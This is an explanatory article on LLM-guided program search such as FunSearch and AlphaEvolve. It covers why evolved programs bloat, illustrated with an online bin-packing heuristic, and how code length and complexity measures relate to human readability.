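# Steering LLM-guided program search toward short and simple code

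## How a language model searches over programs, and where simplicity can enter

LLM-guided program search looks for programs that do some measurable job well. A large language model (LLM) proposes a program, and a fixed piece of code, the evaluator, runs it and returns a numerical score. The search keeps the best-scoring programs and includes them in the model's prompt for its next attempt. Mathematicians have used the method to build combinatorial objects larger than any known before, and engineers have used it to schedule jobs in data centres.

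The search produces ordinary source code, which people can read, though they may not learn much from it. Evolved programs often grow long and accumulate lines that contribute nothing, and the score alone does not penalize those lines. Any rule that favors shorter or simpler programs is called parsimony pressure.

### The loop

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from December 2023, is no longer current, but its successors have kept its basic loop. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) describes that loop in detail.

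The user supplies an evaluator and a seed program, which can be as simple as a function that always returns zero. Results tend to improve if the user also writes a skeleton, which is a fixed program around the one function that the search is allowed to change.

FunSearch then builds a prompt from two earlier programs drawn from its population. It sorts them by score, renames them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and adds the header of a `priority_v2` without a body. The model (Codey, a code-writing model related to Google's PaLM 2) writes the missing body to produce the new candidate.

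Next, the evaluator runs the candidate on a set of test inputs. FunSearch discards any candidate that crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit, or returns an invalid output. It combines each remaining candidate's results into one score, for instance by averaging, and stores the candidate in the population.

FunSearch divides its population of programs into ten islands that evolve separately, so that one mediocre idea can't spread to all of them. Every four hours it wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. To build the next prompt, it picks an island at random and chooses parent programs there, favouring those with high scores and, among programs with identical results, the shorter ones. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

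AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs the same loop with nearly every part enlarged. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), FunSearch evolves a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. The user marks the blocks that may change, and the rest serves as the skeleton. Two Gemini 2.0 models propose edits to the current program, usually as search-and-replace blocks. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, and its evaluator can return several scores at once. For a human reader, the increase in size matters most, because a file of several hundred lines does not fit on one screen, as even a cluttered 20-line function does.

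DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code with the paper, but others have since built open-source versions. OpenEvolve is a coding agent that runs this kind of evolutionary loop, and ShinkaEvolve is a framework for using language models in scientific discovery. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists both among the systems that followed AlphaEvolve.

### A small example: packing bins

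Online bin packing is a good example because the evolved function is tiny. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The skeleton keeps track of the bins. For each new item, it calls the evolved function to score every bin with room, then puts the item in the bin with the highest score.

The usual seed is best fit, a rule that puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space. It takes one line of code, `return item - bins`. LLM4AD's *Online demo*, a worked notebook for a Python toolkit, scores a rule as minus the number of bins it uses, averaged over instances of 5,000 items. Best fit scores −2088.6. With the sign flipped (`bins - item`), every item opens a new bin and the score falls to −5000.

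Romera-Paredes and colleagues also started from best fit. In one experiment, each bin held 150 units and item sizes ranged from 20 to 100. They evolved functions on 20 generated instances of 120 items and chose one using 20 larger instances. They then tested it on a public benchmark that the search had never used, which gives a held-out score. On the benchmark's largest instances, with 1,000 items each, FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while best fit used 4.94% more.

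This is the best function the search found for that benchmark, with the variables renamed:

```python
def rank(item, bins):
    def value(gap):        # gap: room left once the item is in
        if gap <= 2:  return 4
        if gap <= 3:  return 3
        if gap <= 5:  return 2
        if gap <= 7:  return 1
        if gap <= 9:  return 0.9
        if gap <= 12: return 0.95
        if gap <= 15: return 0.97
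        if gap <= 18: return 0.98
        if gap <= 20: return 0.98
        if gap <= 21: return 0.98
        return 0.99
    return [value(b - item) for b in bins]
```

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, noticed that five of the eleven cases never matter. Without them the function looks like this:

```python
def rank(item, bins):
    def value(gap):
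        if gap <= 2:  return 4
        if gap <= 3:  return 3
        if gap <= 5:  return 2
        if gap <= 7:  return 1
        if gap <= 21: return 0.98
        return 0.99
    return [value(b - item) for b in bins]
```

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and three bins have room for it. Adding the item would leave 5 units free in the first bin, 15 in the second, and 110 in the third, which is currently empty. The long version scores the bins 2, 0.97 and 0.99, and the short version scores them 2, 0.98 and 0.99, so both pick the first bin. Without the first bin, both would pick the empty bin over the second.

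An empty bin is always available, and since no item is larger than 100, it always has at least 50 units to spare and a value of 0.99. The middle cases all return lower values, so no item ever goes to a bin with a gap between 8 and 21, whatever their exact values. The two programs therefore pack every item identically and get the same score on any measure computed from the packing. A search that uses only the score can't distinguish between them.

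The equivalence depends on the item sizes, and "same score" always means the same score on a particular set of instances. If the instances mixed tiny items with items of size 130, placing one of the large items in an empty bin would leave only 20 units of space, and the deleted cases could start to change decisions.

Clutter like this is easy to find. One stored candidate in the LLM4AD demo scores −2020.8, clearly better than best fit, but two of the nine statements in its body don't change how it ranks the bins. One rescales all the values to lie between 0 and 1, and the other subtracts the same amount from every bin's value. The comment above the subtraction describes a penalty that "seems to favor items that fit in bins with larger capacities", so a reader who trusted it would misunderstand how the program works.

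### Short, simple, legible

Legibility is how easily and correctly a competent person can tell from the code what a program does and why it works.

One reason to prefer simple code is that people can check it more easily. Google added a heuristic of a few lines, found by AlphaEvolve, to Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines across its data centres. The heuristic recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and because engineers could interpret it, debug it and predict what it would do.

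Another is learning something about the problem. In *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) quote the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg on the evolved programs: "When I study them, I learn something". Ellenberg worked on the project, so he isn't an independent source, but his claim is specific enough to test against what people have learned from the code.

Understanding how a program works also helps people decide where not to reuse it, which they can't learn from its score alone. Herrmann and Pallez ran the bin-packing function above against best fit and found that it does worse when fewer than about 90 items arrive. They attribute this to how the function avoids leaving awkward gaps (a bin with 15 units free can't be filled further, since no item is smaller than 20). It opens new bins instead, which helps only if enough items come later to fill them.

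Short code is often legible, but length, simplicity and legibility are different properties. Length is a count of characters or lines, while simple code has few branches, few operations and few parts that depend on one another. A machine can measure both. Legibility depends on the reader, and short or simple code can still be hard to read. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think their method naturally leans toward brevity, because a search over programs favours objects with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning objects that some short program can produce.

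FunSearch's best function for a second set of bin-packing instances is short but hard to understand. Its body is three statements of arithmetic and a return. The first computes a value for each bin from a sum of three fractions. The second flips the sign for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. The third, `score[1:] -= score[:-1]`, subtracts from each bin's value the value of its neighbour in the list. It is not obvious why a bin's neighbour should matter. Herrmann and Pallez, who work on scheduling, stopped trying to interpret the code at that line and instead compared the function's choices item by item with those of a standard rule. They concluded that it roughly chooses a bin that the item fills exactly; if there is none, the emptiest partly filled bin that would keep more than about 20 units free; and otherwise a new bin. The threshold of about 20 appears nowhere in the code.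 They call the eleven-case ladder the most easily interpretable heuristic in the FunSearch paper, even though it is much longer and includes idle cases.

A longer program can be easier to understand. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes a function with four `if` conditions that built a record-setting collection of vectors. To learn how it worked, the FunSearch team ran the search again from that function, adding a small term to the score that penalised functions for giving high priority to vectors the skeleton then had to reject. The penalty was meant to favour functions that described the collection itself and relied less on the skeleton's filtering. The new function had nine conditions and produced a collection of the same size. The team found it easier to read because the added conditions showed which positions in a vector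 the function treated as a group. A rule that preferred the shorter of two functions with equal scores would have picked the less informative one. However, this is the judgement of the people who built the system about one pair of programs, and they did not test it on other readers.

### Five places to intervene

An LLM-guided program search can favor simplicity at five points: the skeleton, the prompt, the score, the selection of parents and survivors, and the finished program.

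The skeleton determines how much search-generated code there is to read. In the bin-packing setup, people wrote everything except `rank`, so the search can only introduce messy code inside that one small function. If the user let the search change the whole packing program, the messy code could be anywhere.

A user can easily ask for short code in the prompt. AlphaEvolve users already make similar requests in plain language. For the matrix multiplication problems, Novikov and colleagues wanted solutions made of near-whole numbers and asked for them in the prompt. The example programs in the prompt also matter, because the model sees them when it writes its next attempt.

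A user can also change the score that the search maximizes by subtracting a penalty for length or for another complexity measure (a number computed from the code that approximates how hard it is to read). In bin packing, the two versions of `rank` would then get different scores, but the user would have to decide how many extra bins a deleted line is worth. AlphaEvolve can optionally use a separate model call to grade programs on qualities that are hard to put in a formula (simplicity is the stated example). The grade is then used alongside the other scores or as a reason to discard the program.

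Selection can favour simple programs without changing their scores, through the choice of which programs become parents and which stay in the population. It can also use length without favouring short programs. AlphaEvolve's database borrows from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that groups programs by chosen traits and keeps the best one in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such traits. Grouping by length helps both short and long programs stay in the population.

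Last, someone can tidy the winning program after the search is over. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did a little of this by hand before printing their FunSearch programs, removing unused lines, renaming some variables and adding comments. The five idle cases in the bin-packing function remained after this clean-up. Each of those cases still runs and returns a number, so it takes an argument about empty bins and item sizes to see that the number never matters.

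## Why evolved programs grow

The idle cases in the bin-packing function are a small example of bloat, which is growth in a program's length without a matching gain in score. Some growth is necessary, because a search that starts from a one-line function has to add code to improve. A long final program is only a problem if the extra lines don't improve its score.

Researchers first noticed bloat in the early 1990s in genetic programming, an older method that evolves programs through random edits. A genetic programming system usually stores a program as a tree, with each operation above the values it works on. Mutation replaces a random branch with a new random one, while crossover replaces it with a branch from another program. Very often, the average program stayed about the same size for a while and then started growing quickly, with little or no improvement in score.

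### Explanations from genetic programming

Much of the extra code did nothing. Researchers call code an intron if it never runs or if the program discards its result. Introns tend to be small branches near the tips of the tree. When crossover replaces one of these branches, the child scores exactly as well as its parent, and the new branch is bigger on average than the old one. So children that keep their parent's score tend to be longer, and neutral code accumulates.

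Introns may also shield useful code from damage, an idea that *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces to Andrew Singleton. Suppose 20 of a program's 100 nodes do useful work. A random edit hits useful code a fifth of the time, and usually damages it. If introns pad the program to 400 nodes, only one edit in 20 hits useful code. The padded program is no better at its job, but more of its children survive. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites experiments that fit this idea, in which deleting the introns in every generation made the search perform significantly worse. However, *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out that shielding also makes a program harder to improve.

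Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on crossover. They used mutation to evolve programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail, and compared runs that selected on score with runs that didn't. They found that selection on score caused the growth. They argued that a search soon runs out of easy improvements and then mostly finds programs that score the same as the ones it already has. Any given behaviour can be written in many more long ways than short ones, so most of these equal-scoring programs are long.

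The bin-packing function illustrates how lopsided the count is. Adding a line of the form `if gap <= k: return v` to the six-case version, in its proper place in the ladder, never changes the packing if `k` is a whole number from 8 to 20 and `v` is anything from 0.00 to 0.98 in steps of 0.01. There are 1,287 ways to add one such line and about 12 trillion ways to add five with different thresholds, one of which gives the version that FunSearch found.

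*The Evolution of Size and Shape*, a later book chapter, tested the shielding explanation and found it incomplete. It attributes growth mostly to the same lopsided count, which would make programs grow by default in any search that lets their length vary. But this growth can be modest. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) proves that, for a very simple mutation-only system on two artificial problems, trees with no size control exceed the size they need only by a factor that grows slowly, like a power of a logarithm.

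### What carries over to language models

Shielding should mostly disappear when a language model makes the edits. It works when edits are random, because most of them then fall in a long stretch of useless code. A model reads the program first and can choose to edit the line that matters. The explanation based on small branches near the tips of the tree doesn't transfer well either, because the model isn't swapping random branches.

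The counting argument is harder to dismiss, since the score still ignores length. But it assumes that the search moves fairly freely through the space of programs, so it finds long programs more often because there are more of them. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested whether models do this. They had a model mutate a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, with no selection. The programs were written in a small purpose-built language and steered an agent around a grid. When comparing program structures, the team ignored which particular action, direction or test filled each slot.

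Random branch mutation went through about 143 different structures per chain, while the median chain with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went through about 10. One typical chain ended up alternating between two programs for most of its 300 steps. This is very unlike a drift into the many possible long programs, although the experiment counted structures rather than lines, and the random baseline had a cap on tree depth.

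The result also depends heavily on the prompt and the model. When the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications", the same Gemini model averaged 140 structures, about as many as random mutation. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached up to 225. The team ran two models both with and without reasoning, and both explored more with it. The counting argument may therefore apply better to newer models than to the small model used for most of these chains, but this is a guess, because the model comparison had only one chain per combination of model and prompt.

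When a score ignores how much of a resource programs use, the search doesn't favor programs that use less, and this certainly carries over to LLM-guided search. In *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, Lin, Nian and Fang (2026) evolved programs that use a language model to find and rank documents. When the score measured only ranking quality, the programs used about 71,800 tokens per query. When it also counted tokens, they used 12,676, and ranking quality fell from 0.346 to 0.305 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Token use isn't the same as program length, but the same mechanism produces bloat, because a component that helps slightly will stay if the score ignores the tokens it uses or the code it adds.

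### Asked to improve, models add

Language models also lengthen programs for a reason that doesn't apply to random mutation. They are usually asked to improve the program, and they tend to respond by adding code. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), GPT-5.1 was asked to make code more readable when it needed little or no improvement. After five rounds, the code had grown from 58 lines to over 73. *Show and Tell* (2025) describes the same tendency when models were asked to improve code for readability, maintainability and error handling. The code grew under every prompt style tested. Some of that growth is reasonable, since error handling takes up lines.

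In a program search, adding code is also safer than rewriting it. A model that rewrites a working rule may break it, while adding a special case for the inputs the program handled badly leaves the rest of the program unchanged. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had coding agents extend their own programs over several rounds, and the agents tended to patch new logic into existing functions. In a code-search tool, one function reached 117 lines, with a branch for each kind of rule chained inside a single loop.

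The agents had to add features in every round, so their programs were expected to get longer. But adding features doesn't have to increase the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated, and Orlanski and colleagues found that this share rose in 75.5% of the agents' attempts. By this measure, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects.

Training may be part of the reason evolved programs grow. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of model-written code, mentions two possible causes. Models trained on human ratings learn to give longer answers because the reward models that stand in for the raters score longer answers higher. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, also has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Both findings concern answer length in general, and according to the review, neither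 line of research looked at code quality directly.

### What recorded runs look like

Direct measurements of growth during a search are fairly recent. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) plotted every program in a run as a point joined to its parent, with time on one axis and a property of the code on the other, such as its token count (the number of words and symbols). In runs of LLaMEA, a framework that evolves complete optimisation algorithms, the token count rose over time, most clearly when GPT-4o wrote the edits.

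Whether the extra code helped depended on the task. More complex programs tended to score better on bin packing and on black-box optimisation (finding the lowest point of a function that the program can only sample), but worse on the travelling salesperson problem, where the aim is to find a short route through a set of cities. The positive correlations are weak evidence that complexity helps, because programs from late in a run are usually both longer and better than early ones, and the length may not have contributed to the improvement. The models used, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, are also all old by now.

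*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger and newer record. Its dataset, EvoTrace, holds 121 complete runs of 100 iterations each, with 10,672 distinct programs and their prompts and scores. A companion package, EvoReplay, can rerun individual steps with or without changes. The runs cover the frameworks OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA (in which the model draws lessons in plain language from earlier attempts) and EvoX (which adapts its search strategy during the run). Five models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google wrote the edits.

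Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles or placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The other ten are C++ problems from AtCoder's heuristic contests, which give each program a score instead of a pass or fail.

Program growth varies by task. On the mathematics tasks, the best program at the end of a run had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the seed and 1.70 times as many numeric constants. On the contest problems, both ratios were about 1.0. The seeds probably explain much of this difference. The contest runs started from long programs and refined them in place, while the mathematics seeds were much shorter and had more room to grow. Some searches produce much more growth. In LLM-Meta-SR, which evolves one component of a symbolic regression system, programs grew to between 80 and 222 lines when nothing limited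 their length.

Length ratios can also mislead, because large growth is not always bloat. In one ShinkaEvolve run, an edit made the program about 40 times longer by replacing a three-line placeholder with a 127-line optimiser, and the score rose by 0.991.

The modest growth in EvoTrace may partly reflect how few edits separate a winner from its seed. The median was six edits on mathematics and four on the contest problems, because most of the 100 iterations went into branches that died out. Growth of 33% over six edits is about 5% per edit. At that rate, a program would be almost 11 times as long as its seed after 50 edits. This extrapolation from two medians is crude, but it suggests some caution about applying EvoTrace's ratios to much longer searches.

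### Which edits survive

Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to label each edit with one or more of nine types. As a check, the first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and chose exactly the same set of labels for 74.5% of them. Changing constants was the most common type. Edits were most likely to raise the score when they added or removed an outside library, made the code faster, or replaced a core part of the algorithm, but these types were less common.

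One type of edit, "composition", adds a new component next to an existing one and keeps both. In one example, the model left a contest program's search unchanged and added another kind of move. Composition's share of the edits that led to a winning program was 1.21 times its share of all edits. It often occurred together with changes to constants, which is consistent with constants growing faster than lines.

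Merging programs is another suspected cause of growth. When a prompt contains two good programs, the easiest way to combine them is to keep both, for example by running each and returning the better result. This is unlikely to lower the score, and it can nearly double the length. The closest match in EvoTrace is composition, but the nine labels don't separate these mergers from other additions, so it is unclear how often they happen.

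Two types of edit could reduce clutter: pruning, which removes part of a program, and refactoring, which reorganises the code without changing what it does. Pelleriti and colleagues don't single out either one as common, likely to raise the score, or overrepresented among the edits that led to winners. Pruning can still help. In one run on the triangle problem, the model deleted the program's whole final phase and the score rose by 0.067, though the same edit also changed several constants.

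In the refactoring example, the edit moved a type definition above the functions that use it, and the score rose by 9,248. Moving a definition can't improve a C++ program that already works, so the parent program most likely failed to compile and the move fixed it. Refactoring usually leaves the score unchanged, so selection on score doesn't favour it.

Deleted code also tends to come back. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. In one case, edits deleted and restored the line `cooling_rate = 0.99992` twice within about 14 iterations. The share of returning lines rose over the course of 118 of the 121 runs. The paper's main text describes these lines as byte-identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ in numbers, comments or spacing, so the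 share of exact repeats is probably lower.

This cycling can bring back clutter that an earlier edit removed. It doesn't necessarily make programs longer, because a returning line may replace another. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what earlier edits deleted.

### Whether the later code was needed

EvoReplay offers a test of how much the later part of a search contributes. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and froze everything except a few constants, usually about six. They then used Bayesian optimisation, a standard tuning method, to try 24 settings of those constants. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 of them, the team compared the result with the best program from the entire run, and **13 of the 15 matched or beat it**. In one triangle run, the full search reached 0.521, while a tuned program from partway through reached 0.886.

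So on these mathematics tasks, a short tuning run could often provide everything that new code from the later iterations added. If the mid-run program is also shorter, stopping early and tuning it would give a simpler program without lowering the score. The experiment wasn't designed to test that, and 15 comparisons is a small sample.

Another experiment suggests that the details of a winning program are partly due to chance. The team took 36 cases where a run had found a new best program and gave a model each prompt ten more times. The new attempts almost never reproduced the original program, but the median attempt reached 76% of its score with different code. Sampling again may therefore avoid at least some of the clutter in a winning program, although the new programs typically scored much lower.

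A program can overfit to the instances used in the search without getting longer, even though overfitting might be expected to add special cases for them. Contest programs typically ended at about the same length as their seeds, yet some did worse on tests they hadn't seen. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored 30 contest runs on AtCoder's private, held-out tests. In nine of them, the public score had improved while the private result got worse, and all four frameworks had at least one such run. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's program lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve's gained 1,606.

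## Measuring length and complexity, and whether the measures track ease of reading

Line counts like those in EvoTrace show that a program grew, but not how much harder it became to read. To favour readable programs, a search needs a measure that it can compute automatically for thousands of candidates. Software engineers have proposed hundreds of complexity measures, mostly to find risky code written by people. Searching for simple programs is a more demanding use of these measures, because the search looks for programs with low scores, and some of those programs are no easier to read.

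### What the measures count

The simplest measure is the number of characters. Counting tokens removes most of the advantage of short names, since `gap` and `g` are one token each. A line count usually leaves out comments and blank lines.

Another option is to count syntax-tree nodes. A parser turns the program into the kind of tree that genetic programming uses, so `gap <= 2` has three nodes, one for the comparison and one for each side. Spacing and line breaks don't affect the count.

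Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. Feitelson (2023) explains in *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension* that, in practice, this is the number of branching instructions plus one. If an `if` combines several conditions, each one counts. McCabe suggested that functions scoring above 10 may need simplifying because they are hard to test.

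Cognitive complexity is a newer variant from SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools. It adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or an `if`, and extra points when one is nested inside another.

Maurice Halstead's measures, from 1977, ignore branching and count symbols. Operators are the symbols that do something, like `+` or `return`, and operands are the names and numbers they act on. If N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of distinct ones, then:

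- Volume: V = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)
- Difficulty: D = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)
- Effort: E = D × V

Halstead's volume is the number of bits needed to write the program if every distinct symbol gets a code of the same length. Difficulty rises with the number of distinct operators and with the average number of times each operand appears. Halstead intended effort as an estimate of the mental work involved. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) gave AlphaEvolve effort as a second objective.

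*Back to the Future* (2026), a paper on predicting code readability, says that the assumptions behind Halstead's formulas are disputed, that some of the apparent relationships follow from his own definitions, and that the empirical support is inconsistent.

### Three versions of one rule

The two versions of the bin-packing function from earlier make a convenient test. A third version is useful too, because the six-case rule also fits on one line:

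```python
def rank(item, bins):
    return [(b-item<=2)+(b-item<=3)+(b-item<=5)+(b-item<=7)+(b-item>21)/2 for b in bins]
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0. A gap of 2 or less makes the first four comparisons true and scores 4, a gap of 3 scores 3, and so on down to 0 for gaps from 8 to 21. Larger gaps score 0.5. The scores differ from those in the six-case version but keep the same order, so the skeleton always picks the same bin.

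Tools differ in what they count as an operator. The table below counts `if`, `return`, `for`, `in`, function calls, and arithmetic and comparison symbols. The operator and operand counts leave out the `def` lines, and their sum is close to the number of syntax-tree nodes.

| Measure | Eleven cases | Six cases | One line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, without spaces and comments | 256 | 158 | 98 |
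| Non-comment lines | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| Operators plus operands | 71 | 41 | 36 |
| Cyclomatic complexity of the most branched function | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Halstead volume | 341 | 177 | 144 |
| Halstead difficulty | 5.8 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| Halstead effort | 1,991 | 954 | 1,296 |

Every measure is lower with six cases than with eleven. Effort falls by half, lines by about a third, and difficulty by only 8%.

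The measures disagree about the one-line version. It is the simplest of the three by characters, lines, branches and volume, but easily the hardest by difficulty, because it repeats `b` and `item` in every comparison. Effort ranks it between the other two. Nobody has tested these three programs on readers, but the ranking by effort seems the most plausible. To find out what happens to a gap of 4, a reader can read the answer directly from the six-case version, but has to evaluate five comparisons and add up the results in the one-line version.

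### Lowering the number without helping the reader

Renaming `item` and `bins` to single letters cuts the one-liner from 98 characters to 74 and leaves every other row of the table unchanged. A character limit therefore rewards cryptic names, and the other measures don't penalize them. *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of how programmers read unfamiliar code, similarly criticizes cyclomatic and cognitive complexity for not reflecting over-abbreviated names or inconsistent style.

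Variable names matter much more in some functions than in others. Feitelson describes an experiment in which nine professional developers had to work out what six functions from popular Java projects did. Some saw the original variable names and others saw a, b, c and so on. For one function, the developers who saw the original names took 2 to 7 minutes, and the others took 12 to 22. Two more functions showed smaller gaps in the same direction. For the remaining three, names made no clear difference to the time, and all four misreadings came from people who had seen the original names. One of those functions had a parameter called `length`, but it was unclear from the name what it was the length of.

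Comments raise a similar problem. A limit on characters or tokens encourages the model to delete them, while a count of non-comment lines lets it add any number without raising the count. Neither measure distinguishes a helpful comment from a misleading one like the description in the LLM4AD program.

An LLM can get around a limit on lines by writing longer lines. Breaking up long lines with an automatic formatter before counting would mostly prevent this. Counting nodes or operators instead avoids the problem entirely.

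Moving work out of sight is harder to prevent. Suppose the thresholds and values of the six-case version sit in two lists, `limits` and `values`, outside the measured function:

```python
def rank(item, bins):
    return [values[bisect_left(limits, b - item)] for b in bins]
```

By the same counting rules, Halstead effort drops from 954 to about 110. The library function `bisect_left` finds where a number belongs in a sorted list. This version is quite good for someone who knows the function, but anyone else will struggle to understand the one line that matters. Most of the search's reward also came from putting the constants where the measure doesn't count them. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from ordinary software, in which four short lines with sensible names fetch a web cookie. Readability measures would rate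 them highly, but a developer who hasn't used that library can't tell whether the call might fail or return nothing.

Halstead's difficulty formula divides by the number of distinct operands, so a program can also score as easier by using more different constants. In the eleven-case version, three cases return 0.98. Changing two of them to 0.981 and 0.982 has no effect on the packing, but it lowers difficulty from 5.8 to 5.33, slightly below the six-case version's, and effort from 1,991 to 1,856. This is a bad property for a measure in LLM-guided search, where changing constants is the most common kind of edit.

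### What happens when people read code

In the largest single test, the measures did not predict human performance on ordinary code well. Scalabrino and colleagues collected 444 evaluations of 50 Java methods from 63 people, 13 of them professional developers and the rest students. Each participant read up to eight methods and said whether they understood each one. If they said yes, they answered three questions about it: what a name meant, what an internal call did, and why the code used some external component.

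The team compared the answers with 121 measures, including line count and cyclomatic complexity. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Removing near-duplicates left 73 measures. Of these, 51 had correlations weaker than 0.1, in either direction, with every indicator of understanding, and the strongest correlation for any measure was about 0.16. The length of a method's longest line was one of the two best predictors of whether people *said* they understood the method, with a correlation of −0.13. Understanding varied slightly more between readers of the same method than between methods for the same reader.

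The three questions may have made the result look worse than it is, because they mostly tested knowledge of the project and its libraries. A count of branches can't predict whether a student knows what an abbreviation stands for. An evolved function like `rank` requires little of this knowledge, so its structure may matter more.

A more favourable result comes from Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*. They combined ten earlier studies, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations, and looked at how cognitive complexity relates to different signs of difficulty:

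| What the studies recorded | Pieces of code | Average correlation | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to understand or finish the task | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Readers' ratings of how easy the code is | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correctness of answers | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

People take longer over complex code and rate it as somewhat harder, but they don't reliably make more mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensate by spending more time.

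Muñoz Barón and colleagues' 0.54 and Scalabrino's 0.16 are closer than they look, partly because they are on different scales (a τ of 0.16 corresponds to about 0.25 on the scale of the combined analysis). More importantly, Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged over all readers of each piece of code before computing correlations, which removes most of the differences between people. The averaged figure is the relevant one when searching for code that most people can read. The individual figure shows that the measure hardly predicts a particular reader's experience at all.

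Cognitive complexity's correlation with understandability doesn't seem to come from its more sophisticated rules. Lavazza (2021), in *An empirical study of the correlation of cognitive complexity-related code measures*, found that a few traditional measures predict cognitive complexity fairly accurately. Lavazza and Morasca (2023), in *An empirical evaluation of the “cognitive complexity” measure*, found that it correlates with understandability about as much as the traditional measures do. Cyclomatic complexity similarly rises and falls with the number of lines, and according to *Back to the Future*, the line count often predicts as well or better.

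Differences in programmers' skill can hide the effect of anything these measures capture. *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto, 2023) reports models that predicted understanding from code measures with an average error of around 30%. The experiment had only three participants, master's students of similar ability who fixed bugs in Java methods. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with seven undergraduates and the same 28 methods, which ranged from 10 to 68 lines of code. No measure tracked the time the undergraduates needed to fix the bug. Their ability varied widely, and one student fixed a method that three others failed on. Both samples are too small to settle much, but this variation could plausibly have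 hidden a modest effect.

*Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) reports that existing readability models correlate only weakly with developers' ratings, and that developers don't always agree with one another.

Predicting which of two programs is easier to read looks more feasible than scoring the readability of one, and program search rarely needs more than the comparison. In *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025) trained models for both tasks on the syntactic features of 150 Java snippets and about 12,500 human measurements. Models that scored a single snippet beat naive guessing by at most 33.4% on average, and often did worse than guessing. Models that compared two snippets beat it by 137.8% on average when they predicted the typical reader, and by 74.7% when they predicted an individual developer.

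These percentages are improvements over two different baselines, not accuracies, so they are only roughly comparable. The snippets in each pair also came from different software, while a search compares closely related programs. Still, the results suggest that features of the code carry usable information about readability, and that much of this information is lost when a model has to score each program separately.

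### Where the counts go wrong

Smaller experiments that change one thing at a time help explain why the correlations are so modest. One of them, which Feitelson describes, gave 220 professional developers short programs that checked whether a number fell in any of several ranges. All the versions did the same job:

| Version | Average time (seconds) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nested `if` statements | 16.7 | 17.5% |
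| One `if` with a compound condition | 23.5 | 8.2% |
| Loop over a list of ranges | 35.0 | 45.0% |
| Loop that calculates the ranges | 46.6 | 32.5% |

In the two-range examples that Feitelson prints, both `if` versions have a cyclomatic complexity of 5 and both loops have a complexity of 4. The loops therefore count as simpler by this measure, even though they took roughly twice as long and caused more errors. The slowest version replaces written-out thresholds with arithmetic, and the one-line `rank` is shortened the same way.

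The details of a loop also affect how often developers misread it, even when its cyclomatic complexity stays the same. In the same experiment, about 10% of developers misread a standard loop that counts up from 0 to n − 1. When the loop started at 1 and also stopped one step early, more than half got it wrong, though they took about as long to read it. They seem to have recognized a familiar pattern and assumed the rest.

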